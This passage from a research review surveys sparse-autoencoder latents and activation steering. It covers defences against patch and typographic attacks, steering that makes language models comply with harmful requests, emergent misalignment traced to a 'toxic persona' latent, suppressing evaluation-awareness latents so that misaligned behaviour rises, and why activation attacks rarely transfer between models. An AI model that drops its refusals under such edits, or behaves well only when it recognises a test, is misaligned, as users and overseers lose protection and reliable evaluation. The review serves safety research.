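where $z_i$ is the latent's value and $d_i$ its direction. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.2 and 0.3, so the defence weakens the latent without removing it.

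The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task. In the intermittent attacks, the patch was visible during 3 or 10 short intervals.

| Model and attack | No defence | Suppress when detected | Suppress always |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, none | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
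| $\pi_{0.5}$, constant | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA, none | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
| SmolVLA, 3 intervals | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA, 10 intervals | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| SmolVLA, constant | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The benefit is small. Each figure for the intermittent attacks comes from 500 runs, and if we treat the runs as independent, only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is larger than two standard errors. On SmolVLA, the defence reduced performance without an attack by more than it improved performance under either intermittent attack.

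Some evidence suggests that the choice of latent matters. For $\pi_{0.5}$ with 10 intervals, Horiba and colleagues also suppressed random latents, and none helped as much as the selected one. But some helped a little, so part of the gain may come from weakening the activation in almost any direction while the patch is in view.

If the patch misdirected the robot mainly through this latent, suppressing the latent should have helped most under the constant attack, where the patch is always present, but it made $\pi_{0.5}$ worse. The model also needs the latent for normal work, since suppressing it all the time without an attack cut success from 54.4% to 35.2%. The SAE's training data contained no patches, so nothing in its training favored a latent dedicated to them. Most likely the latent represents something useful that the patch also happens to activate, so "attack-related" describes only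 when it is active.

One of the team's extra tests resembles a copy/paste attack. They put a picture of a robot gripper into the camera's view, without optimising it against the model. This lowered the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ more than the optimised patch did, to 30.4% with 3 intervals and 4.4% with 10. Perhaps the model processed the picture as the robot's own gripper. The defence also worked much better against the picture, raising the rates to 46.4% and 33.6%, although the researchers had retrained the detector on it.

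The detectors didn't generalise reliably to other patches. The one trained on the optimised patch caught 6% of white patches and 2% of black ones, but every patch of random noise. It seems to respond more to noisy texture than to attacks as such, and the main doubt about the shared latents in SAEgis is that they may do the same. The detector trained on the gripper caught between 16% and 23% of the white, black and noise patches, with more false alarms. Horiba and colleagues leave tests on unseen attacks to future work.

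### Finding the parts of CLIP that read text

Latents have been more useful for defending against written labels, such as the "iPod" note that makes CLIP misclassify an apple. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a strong defence against these attacks that acts directly on the latents. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use latents only to find the attention heads that process text, then act on those heads.

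Liu and colleagues' dictionary has a separate encoder for each attention head, so every latent belongs to one head. To find the latents for text, they compare the CLIP vectors of the pictures that activate each latent. Pictures that activate a latent for a written word may have nothing in common except that word, so their vectors are less alike than those of pictures that activate a latent for Siamese cats. As a second check, they add text to unlabelled pictures and calculate how much each latent depends on the part with the text. The defence then suppresses the heads whose latents mostly respond to text by making them attend less to the pieces of the picture and more to a summary token.

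Accuracy improved by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four sets of pictures with misleading text, and fell by at most about 1% on ordinary pictures. A variant that acts only when a head's output is unusually strong almost eliminated this drop.

This worked far better than the robot defence, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose their targets. Horiba and colleagues picked a latent because it was active at the same time as the patch. Liu and colleagues picked heads whose latents respond to writing, whether or not anyone is attacking the model, and those heads do little else. They also had a big advantage. Researchers had known since 2021 that written words fool CLIP, so the latents only had to help locate and repair that fault.

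## Steering a model along a dictionary direction

The defences for CLIP and the robot changed a model's activations to stop an attack. The same kind of edit, such as adding $\alpha d_i$ for some latent $i$, can also make a model fail.

Steering is available only to a model's developer, people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, and customers of the few services that offer it. These people usually have other ways to make a model misbehave, such as fine-tuning it on harmful examples. An edit made for one model also generally fails when copied into another, so steering is not very practical as an attack. Researchers mostly use it to test whether safety training survives a disturbance inside the model, or whether a latent does what its label suggests.

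Steering tests need a control because any large enough change to the activation will disrupt the model's behavior. Adding a random vector of the same length shows roughly how much damage comes from the size of the edit alone. A randomly chosen latent from the same dictionary is a better control for testing whether the label explains the effect. SAE training fits the dictionary to the model's activations, so almost any latent might have more effect than a random vector, whatever its label.

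### Random vectors and latents in *The Rogue Scalpel*

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether steering makes language models comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. They steered models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, along random vectors. They also steered along lat
directions from one SAE, which the company Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers that this model had judged harmful and disagreed with 6 of the judgments.

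The edits were very large. Korznikov and colleagues set the length of each vector to $c$ times the average length of the activations at that layer, with $c$ between 0.75 and 2 in the main experiments. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by an angle whose cosine is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

At $c=2$, the cosine similarity between the original and steered activations is 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees, and the original accounts for a fifth of the steered activation's squared length.

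The first experiment used a single harmful request and 1,000 vectors of each type. Random vectors made Llama-3-8B comply up to 8% of the time, at $c=2$, and Falcon3-7B up to 4%, at $c=1$. Stronger edits didn't always produce more compliance, because the text eventually became incoherent. Edits to late layers had much less effect than edits to early or middle ones. With the same model, layer and strength, latents produced compliance rates 2 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors. With 1,000 vectors of each type, that gap is probably not due to chance, but it comes from only one request.

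They then used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set:

| Vectors | Model | Position of layer | $c$ | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | Llama-3-8B | One third | 2.0 | 17% |
| 1,000 random | Qwen2.5-7B | One third | 1.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 latents | Llama-3.1-8B | Two thirds | 2.0 | 11% |

These rows can't settle whether latents are worse than random vectors, since the models and layers differ. The paper is also inconsistent about the overall range for random vectors, which is 2% to 27% in the abstract and 1% to 13% in the conclusion. (The 27% matches the rate for Llama-3-8B on its worst category of request.)

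Another pair of results suggests that the dictionary matters little. On Llama-3.1-8B, 353 of the 1,000 latents got the model to comply with at least five of the 100 requests. When Korznikov and colleagues added 1,000 random vectors at the middle layer with $c=0.75$, less than half the strength used for the latents, 387 did the same. The middle layer is probably easier to disturb, so this comparison isn't fair either. The case that interpretable directions are especially dangerous therefore rests mainly on those few percentage points for a single request.

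The labels did not help predict which latents were harmful. Some of the most harmful had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". The "brand identity" latent also worked on several chosen requests through Goodfire's public steering service, at its default strength. This isn't surprising, because most concepts in a dictionary are harmless. The bigger obstacle to listing dangerous latents is that even the worst one worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one category of request did little to predict success on another.

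Earlier research had found that a single direction controls much of the refusal behaviour of chat models. Researchers compute it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The 30 most harmful latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with this direction, so their effect probably doesn't come from pointing against refusal. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that they interfere with the model's nonlinear computations in a more complicated way.

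Size may also be part of the answer. Models like Llama rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. If an edit adds a perpendicular vector with $c=2$, the rescaling shrinks everything already in the activation to 45% of its former size, including any refusal signal. That could weaken refusal even without any overlap. But size wouldn't explain why some vectors work on a given request and others of the same length don't.

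### Safety losses from harmless goals

Two audits from 2026 looked at steering that a developer might do for ordinary reasons. Both used vectors made from pairs of contrasting texts, not SAE latents.

In *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), the developer steers the model and the attacker can only send it requests. The paper tests one vector meant to reduce unnecessary refusals and another meant to make the model answer in JSON, a structured data format. On Gemma-7B, the first lowered the refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of answers that were valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

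The vectors also weakened refusals of harmful requests. With no attack beyond the steering, the compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. A vector against refusal would be expected to reduce even the refusals that the developer wanted to keep. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because the format has nothing to do with safety. The next table gives Llama-2-7B's rates of harmful answers under three automated attacks.

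| Attack | Number of requests | Not steered | Steered towards compliance | Steered towards JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |

For PAIR, the JSON vector's effect amounts to two more successes in 50, which could easily be chance. The CoP results are much firmer.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. If the model starts differently, such as by opening a JSON structure, it tends to continue the answer. They also explain the effect geometrically. If the model refuses when a score $w\cdot h$ is high enough, adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the score by $\alpha\,w\cdot v$, which can take a harmful request below the threshold even if $v$ has nothing to do with harm. In a two-dimensional map of the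 activations, steering moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a line, but such maps distort distances, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

The main comparisons are with the unsteered model, not with a model steered by a random vector of the same length. Given the results for random vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel*, some of the loss might come from steering in any direction, not just the JSON one. Replacing the JSON vector with such a random vector would show how much of the 11.5% remains.

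*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the overlap between steering and refusal. (This is a different Li from the one whose team attacked SAE latents by changing words.) The team steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. The success rate of simple attacks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42% without an attack, and to 80% with one.

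The names of the traits were a poor guide to how steering affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant, as one might expect. But steering towards coordinating with other AIs made models safer by this measure. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights did too, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effects much better. In five of the six models, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in how strongly they changed the success rate of one attack. For Qwen2.5-14B, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction raised the rate by about 18 percentage points more per unit of strength than one at right angles to it. The smallest model showed no such relationship. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the close fit warrants some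 caution.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and Fastowski's team removed it from each vector before steering:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, with length one. If the overlap were the whole cause, the edited vectors should have had almost no effect on safety. Instead, the average effect shrank by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. The team suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. It is also possible that vectors that overlap with refusal share something else that does most of the damage. Removing an equally large component along some other direction would have been a helpful control, because any removal shortens the vector a little.

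The latents in *The Rogue Scalpel* had close to zero overlap with refusal, so this explanation doesn't fit them. The two results needn't conflict, because a vector made from contrasting answers may contain some refusal or agreement, and steering weakly along it could be enough. The latents contained little of either, but Korznikov's team steered extremely strongly.

### Latents that did identify a fault

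Steering with a named latent has helped diagnose emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's SAE latents before and after this kind of training, then steered with each of the latents whose activity had risen most. The most notable, a "toxic persona" latent, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

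These researchers selected latents partly for their effect on the model and described them afterwards, so they didn't rely on a label to guess what steering would do. The description also suggests that the damage spreads because the model learns to imitate a type of character, not just to write bad code. In some cases the latent was already more active when the usual test still found no misalignment, so it can help predict misalignment. A few hundred good training examples were enough to repair the model without using the latent.

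*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the same fault with a steering vector, which is the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and the original on the same prompts. Adding a vector from insecure-code training to the original Qwen3.5-27B produced coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request, and more of them overall than the fine-tuning itself. The unsteered model gave almost none. The vector contains whatever the fine-tuning changed but, unlike the persona latent, comes with no description of what that was.

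Anthropic has used latents to study whether its models behave well only because they recognise a test. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in 2025, describes suppressing internal representations linked to this recognition. In some tests, this increased misaligned behaviour more than suppressing randomly chosen latents did, so the increase is unlikely to have come just from disturbing the model.

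It is unclear what the suppressed latents do. One was related to fake or suspicious content, which a model might need to detect both artificial scenarios and requests for help with fraud. Suppressing it could therefore make the model behave worse for either reason. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering with single vectors may soon fail on stronger models, and that anyone who uses it to counter evaluation awareness should plan for this.

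### One latent at several strengths

People usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that a single check can miss a lot. In Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they vary the strength, steer with several latents together, and compare the results with random directions.

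One Qwen latent was most active when the model wrote that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or feelings. If the latent simply produced such disclaimers, adding more of it should produce more of them. When the researchers asked the model about its own nature, they got this:

| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

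At +500, the model often wrote like a philosopher instead, saying that it was deep in contemplation and pondering the nature of thought. Much of the text was repetitive, which weakens this evidence. Only 12 of 96 answers at +500 passed a check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text flagged none of the answers at +500, so researchers who relied on such a check could easily mistake damaged text for a change of style.

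Gemma gave a much cleaner result. Steering against a latent for disclaimers and comparisons with humans, at about a quarter of the activation's usual length, reduced disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%. The model also wrote as "we" in all the steered answers, compared with 6% of the others, and its text was about as varied as usual. The label accurately described when the latent was active, but it was not enough to predict that turning the latent down would produce "we".

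This may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen latents most associated with how the model talks about itself and found no further clean example. But they note that Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths where its style changed, so the screen had little chance of finding one.

In another case, a latent's label was a fairly good guide to the effect of steering. Llama-3.1-8B has a latent for an encyclopedic way of talking about science and AI. Adding it at about 30% of the activation's usual length put the associated vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers about recipes, car engines and flat tyres, most of which remained fluent.

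The study's best test against random directions used three Qwen latents labeled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a coefficient of 500 did not impair the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Subtracting all three at that coefficient sometimes produced a recipe with its usual layout but meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted these codes and compared the counts with those from other edits.

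| Edit | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| All three latents | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy latent alone, at twice the coefficient | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |

The first three edits were matched by how much each changed the length and angle of the activation. The other sets of three had about the same combined length as the original set. So the codes come from removing these three latents specifically, not just from making a large edit or removing any three latents.

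However, random directions also damaged the text, reducing its variety to 65% of normal, exactly as much as the philosophy latent did. The combined edit differed mainly in the type of damage it caused. One bad answer in 90 is too few to tell whether a single latent differs from a random direction. Nobody would expect from the labels that removing philosophy, disclaimers and wonder would affect a recipe for tomato soup.

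### Choosing latents by their geometry

If labels don't predict side effects, the dictionary itself might. Interference changes another latent's signal by $\alpha\,w_j\cdot d_i$ at the layer where the edit is made. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, extends this to later layers. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the value of a later latent as a function of the activation, then for a small edit

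$$\Delta\phi_j\approx\alpha\,\nabla_h\phi_j(h)\cdot d_i$$

An edit should disturb many later latents if its direction overlaps with many of their gradients. Calculating all the gradients takes a lot of computation, so Duan looked for signs that are easier to compute, such as how many other dictionary directions lie close to a latent's own, which latents tend to be active with it, and how it directly affects the model's next-word scores.

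Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured whether each latent changed the model's output consistently across texts, and how many later latents it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output. The signs that take little compute to measure predicted both results better than the latent's frequency or typical strength did, although only weakly in Gemma-2-2B.

The best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2-small it was crowding, while in Pythia-70M the direct effect on next-word scores best predicted disturbance. Duan then used the predictions to choose latents and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2-small, the chosen latents were more consistent and caused less disturbance. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only in consistency, and in Llama-3.1-8B only in causing less disturbance. An engineer would therefore have to repeat the whole process for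 each model and dictionary.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly latents related to refusal must be steered, using the smallest coefficient $\alpha$ that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed a smaller coefficient. The rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, but only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding helped predict whether steering a latent would work at all, but not how much steering it needed. The relationship also weakened or disappeared in the deepest layers they tested.

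Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering with one latent also pushes its neighbours. If the neighbours also promote refusal, a smaller coefficient is enough, but the labelled latent may then account for only part of the effect. Crowded latents could be the easiest to steer with and also among the least specific. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so they can't say how often this happens.

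### One vector for four tasks

All this work assumes that a direction stands for roughly one thing, and that adding more of it gives more of that thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out to break this assumption. He used optimisation to find a single vector $v$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$, such that adding $\alpha_i v$ steers a language model towards only the $i$-th of four tasks. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment.

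This is possible because a network's response to a direction doesn't have to grow steadily. Suppose that a layer reads the strength $s$ of some direction and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$$

The result is zero up to $s=1$, rises to 0.5 at $s=1.5$, and is zero again from $s=2$ onwards. Other combinations could respond to other ranges, so one direction can trigger different behaviour at different strengths. (This is a made-up example, not a mechanism that Hewitt found in a model.)

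In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task. Someone who had tested each vector separately and labelled both correctly would still be wrong about what they do together. The three Qwen latents that ruined the recipes are a less contrived example of the same problem.

An obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because he searched for them, much as an attacker searches for a pattern of pixels, whereas an SAE's directions come from what the model normally represents. Hewitt sees no reason to call SAE directions more natural, and notes that vectors found by optimisation steer better and do less harm to text quality. He invites anyone who thinks the difference matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

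The objection still has some force. His experiments prove that directions like this exist, which is enough to refute the claim that every direction has one meaning. But they don't measure how common such directions are in a dictionary, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular latent. So far the grids show one clean case in Gemma, and the screen of Qwen was very unlikely to find another.

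People who find steering useful can accept all of this. They need a certain vector at a certain strength to do a certain job, which they can test directly even if not every direction has a single meaning. Hewitt himself says that adding vectors works well and that his results don't rule out some directions being truly linear. He objects to relying on the assumption instead of testing. On this view, labels are a good way to choose which latents to try first, and testing their effect on the model shows which to keep. OpenAI's researchers chose their candidates by a rise in activity instead of by label, but they also used steering to find which ones mattered.

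I think this is the best reply, and it is enough to justify steering as a way to control a model. It helps less when someone wants to learn what is wrong with a model by reading labels, because the tests have to cover much more than the label mentions. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, amplifying refusal latents made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, as their label would suggest, but also lowered its scores on several benchmarks unrelated to refusal.

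## Whether feature-level attacks transfer to other models

Researchers who steer a model usually find the direction inside that same model. An attacker without access to the target's internals would have to take a direction from a model whose internals they can access. Gupta and colleagues asked why these directions fail to transfer even though altered images and text often do. They started with a case simple enough to allow a proof.

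### Same function, different coordinates

Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ activations, $\phi(x)$, and then computes its output as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. We can build a second network from it with any invertible matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

The two matrices cancel, because $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, so the networks give the same output for every input, including every altered input $x+\delta$. An attack on the input has the same effect on both networks, whether the attacker adds faint noise or pastes in a traffic light.

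An activation edit adds $\delta$ after the network has computed its activations. In the first network this changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$. In the second, the change is

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta=w\cdot Q\delta$$

The harm is equal only if $w\cdot Q\delta=w\cdot\delta$. The paper treats this as equivalent to $w^{\top}Q=w^{\top}$, but that stricter condition is needed only if every possible edit must transfer.

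In two dimensions, for example, let $w=(1,0)$ and let $Q$ be a quarter turn, so that $\tilde w=(0,-1)$. The edit $(1,0)$ adds 1 to the first network's output and leaves the second's unchanged. The edit $(1,1)$ adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The edit $(1,-1)$ adds 1 to both, but an attacker who knows only the first network has no reason to choose it, since an edit of the same length along $w$ would add more to that network's output.

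### A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions

For a given length, the most harmful edit to the first network points along $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If every rotation is equally likely, $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of its $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so the average of $R^2$ is $1/H$. The average size of $R$ is about

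$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models with about 8 billion parameters, this comes to 0.0125. A copied edit would typically have about 1% of its original effect, and half the time that effect would be in the wrong direction. The chance of a large ratio is tiny:

$$\Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\Big)$$

For $t=0.1$ the right-hand side is $2e^{-20.5}$, or less than 3 in a billion. The chance of a large ratio falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the typical size of the harm falls much more slowly, halving when the network is four times as wide. Gupta and colleagues say at one point that the size itself falls exponentially, which contradicts their own formula.

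A direction labelled "legal text" transfers no better than an unlabelled one when someone copies its numbers into a second model, because the model's calculation doesn't depend on whether a person can describe the edit.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give a reason to consider rotations in particular. Most language models rescale the activation to a standard length before each block of layers uses it. Because of this step, if one stretches some directions more than others, adjusting the weights can't restore the model's original function. The weights can compensate only for a rotation or reflection, combined with an equal stretch in all directions. This constraint on a single model doesn't show that two separately trained models differ by a rotation, let alone a random one, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may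 differ in other ways.

### Copying edits between trained networks

In their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Each network was right about 95% of the time. Using 20 pictures from one class, they searched for a single change that would make a network give all 20 a chosen wrong label. They made the change either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers, and optimised it against one, three, five or seven of the networks.

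The pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. The activation edits succeeded on the networks they were made for and mostly failed on others. The only edits that sometimes transferred were those at the first of the four layers, perhaps because the networks' representations have had little chance to diverge by that layer. A larger budget made the edits stronger on the original networks but didn't help them transfer to others.

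Optimising against seven networks didn't help either, which fits the random-rotation picture. In a wide layer, one vector can have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt7\approx0.38$ with each of seven unrelated directions and near zero with an eighth.

The pixel attacks may have been easier because their budgets were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the experiment's smallest budget, 0.25, is about eight times the common limit of 8/255. A change that large can draw a visible hint of the target class on the picture, which would affect every network. This could exaggerate the advantage of attacking the input, but it wouldn't explain why the activation edits failed.

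For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are learned vectors that enter the model in place of the vectors for ordinary tokens. The team optimised these prompts to undo safety training in eight models, grouped by width so that a prompt made for one model would fit another in its group. They repeated each attack five times, and success on the attacked model varied a lot from run to run. The prompts almost never increased harmful output on other models, however well they had worked on the original.

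Soft prompts transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model with 3 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at several stages. Many attacks succeeded as often on another version as on the one they were made for. When two of these versions processed the same text, their activations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

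The team also compared the models with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar pattern. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change this score. The fine-tuned versions all scored above 0.99, but so did some pairs of independent models. The formula in the paper leaves out the centring step, which may have raised the scores. High CKA with low cosine similarity would be expected if two models had learned a similar arrangement in different coordinates. A vector copied from one model to another works only if their coordinates match too.

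Gupta and colleagues suggest that if large models' representations are converging, as some researchers argue, a single activation attack might eventually work on many models. But even if models converge on the same arrangement, each could have it in a different orientation, and copied vectors would still fail. The more immediate risk is to models fine-tuned from the same open weights, where copying already works.

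### When a picture behaves like an activation edit

Earlier studies found that pictures optimised to undo the safety training of one vision-language model didn't work on others, even when they were optimised against eight models at once. Text attacks transfer better. Gupta and colleagues optimised text against two vision-language models at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success rates on the others ranged from 0% to 100%, and were generally higher when the models shared a language backbone, the language model that such a system is built on.

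In these systems, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors and a component called a projector passes them to the language model. The team found that no two models had similar vectors just after the projector. Attacks did transfer when the team optimised those vectors directly against the language model instead of optimising a picture. They conclude that the projector stops picture attacks from transferring, and that for the language model a picture is more like an activation edit than an input. The models whose image representations became similar again in later layers had the same language backbone, so this may be much the same effect as with the fine-tuned Llama models.

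The explanation is reasonable, but it stretches the original distinction. A picture is an input to the whole system, and in the proof every input attack transfers because the two networks compute the same function. If the picture attacks fail to transfer, the systems must compute different functions on those pictures. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a simpler case, a task on which attacks don't transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. Changing the input avoids the mismatch in coordinates, but an attack transfers only if the second model makes the same mistake.

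### Pixel attacks that aim at internal features

In other research, attacks optimised on a network's internal features have transferred better than attacks optimised on its output. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' result because these attacks change pixels, which makes them input attacks in the terms of the proof. The attacker uses the first network's features to choose the change, and the second network computes its own features from the altered picture, so no vector has to fit another network's coordinates.

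Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, introduced one of the early versions. It takes a picture $x$ and a picture $x_t$ of the target class, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|h_L(x+\delta)-h_L(x_t)\|_2$$

where $h_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. The class scores play no part in the search. A follow-up, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the single target picture with a small classifier that estimates from the activations at a chosen layer how likely the picture is to belong to the target class. The table shows how often the second network gave the chosen wrong answer.

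| Test | Largest pixel change | Best output-based attack | Feature-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 42.5% | 75.1% |
| 2019, CIFAR-10, VGG19 to ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 37.7% | 55.6% |
| 2019, ImageNet, DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 2020, ImageNet, DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 0.063 | 2.2% | 30.9% |
| 2020, ImageNet, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 0.063 | 2.9% | 24.3% |

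In the 2019 ImageNet test, the feature-based attack caused the second network to misclassify images 80.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the output-based attack, but it hardly ever produced the intended mistake. The 2020 version did far better, and it worked best when it used layers in the middle of the network. The researchers suggest that the early layers haven't yet formed the classes, while the last layers process them in ways specific to one network.

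The output-based attacks in this table turned out to be weak baselines. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used an attack that raises the target's class score, with random transformations of the picture and 300 steps of optimisation. At the same pixel budget, it transferred from an ordinary ResNet50 to DenseNet-121 77.9% of the time. The feature-based attack of 2020 transferred 24.3% of the time between the same two kinds of network, though Springer and colleagues quote 57.9% for it elsewhere. The test pictures and optimisers differ, so this doesn't prove that attacking the output is better, but it does suggest that a good part of the feature-based attack's earlier advantage came from comparing it with weak baselines.

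Their own improvement came from making the attacks on different source networks, ResNet50s that had been adversarially trained against very small changes. The robustness figure in the next table is the length of the changes used in training. For comparison, the attacks themselves could have a length of up to about 24.

| Second network | Ordinary source | Source robust to 0.1 | Source robust to 1 |
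|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

These figures all come from the same output-based attack. To find out why the source network mattered, Springer and colleagues altered one image to match another's features in the source network's layer just before the class scores. They then ran both images through a second network and measured the cosine similarity of its activations. With an ordinary source network, the average similarity was 0.33 in VGG16 and 0.07 in a vision transformer. With a slightly robust source network, it rose to 0.53 and 0.20. It fell again when the source network had undergone much stronger adversarial training.

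They conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, while a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every network they tested. A baseline would have helped, because even two unrelated pictures have some similarity. Still, the result explains why aiming at internal features isn't enough to make an attack transfer. If the features are mostly specific to one network, the attack will mostly work only on that network.

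The most recent of these studies, *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), leads to a similar conclusion. Its attack, dSVA, uses features from DINO and MAE, two transformers trained on pictures without class labels. DINO mostly captures overall shape, while MAE captures finer texture. The attack trains a generator to make faint changes that push a picture's features in both models away from their original values. The next table gives averages over the 12 other networks in the main test, counting any wrong answer as a success.

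| Attack | Source network | What it aims at | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | Features | 79.5% |
| CDA | Transformer trained with labels | Output | 75.6% |
| dSVA | MAE | Features | 66.4% |
| dSVA | DINO | Features | 65.1% |
| MI-FGSM | Transformer trained with labels | Output | 44.9% |
| BIA | Transformer trained with labels | Features | 26.1% |

The best and worst attacks both target features. With a single source network, the output-based CDA beat both versions of dSVA. When Wu and colleagues applied their method to the transformer trained with labels, it did worse on every network than with either DINO or MAE. The choice of source network therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between targeting features and targeting output.

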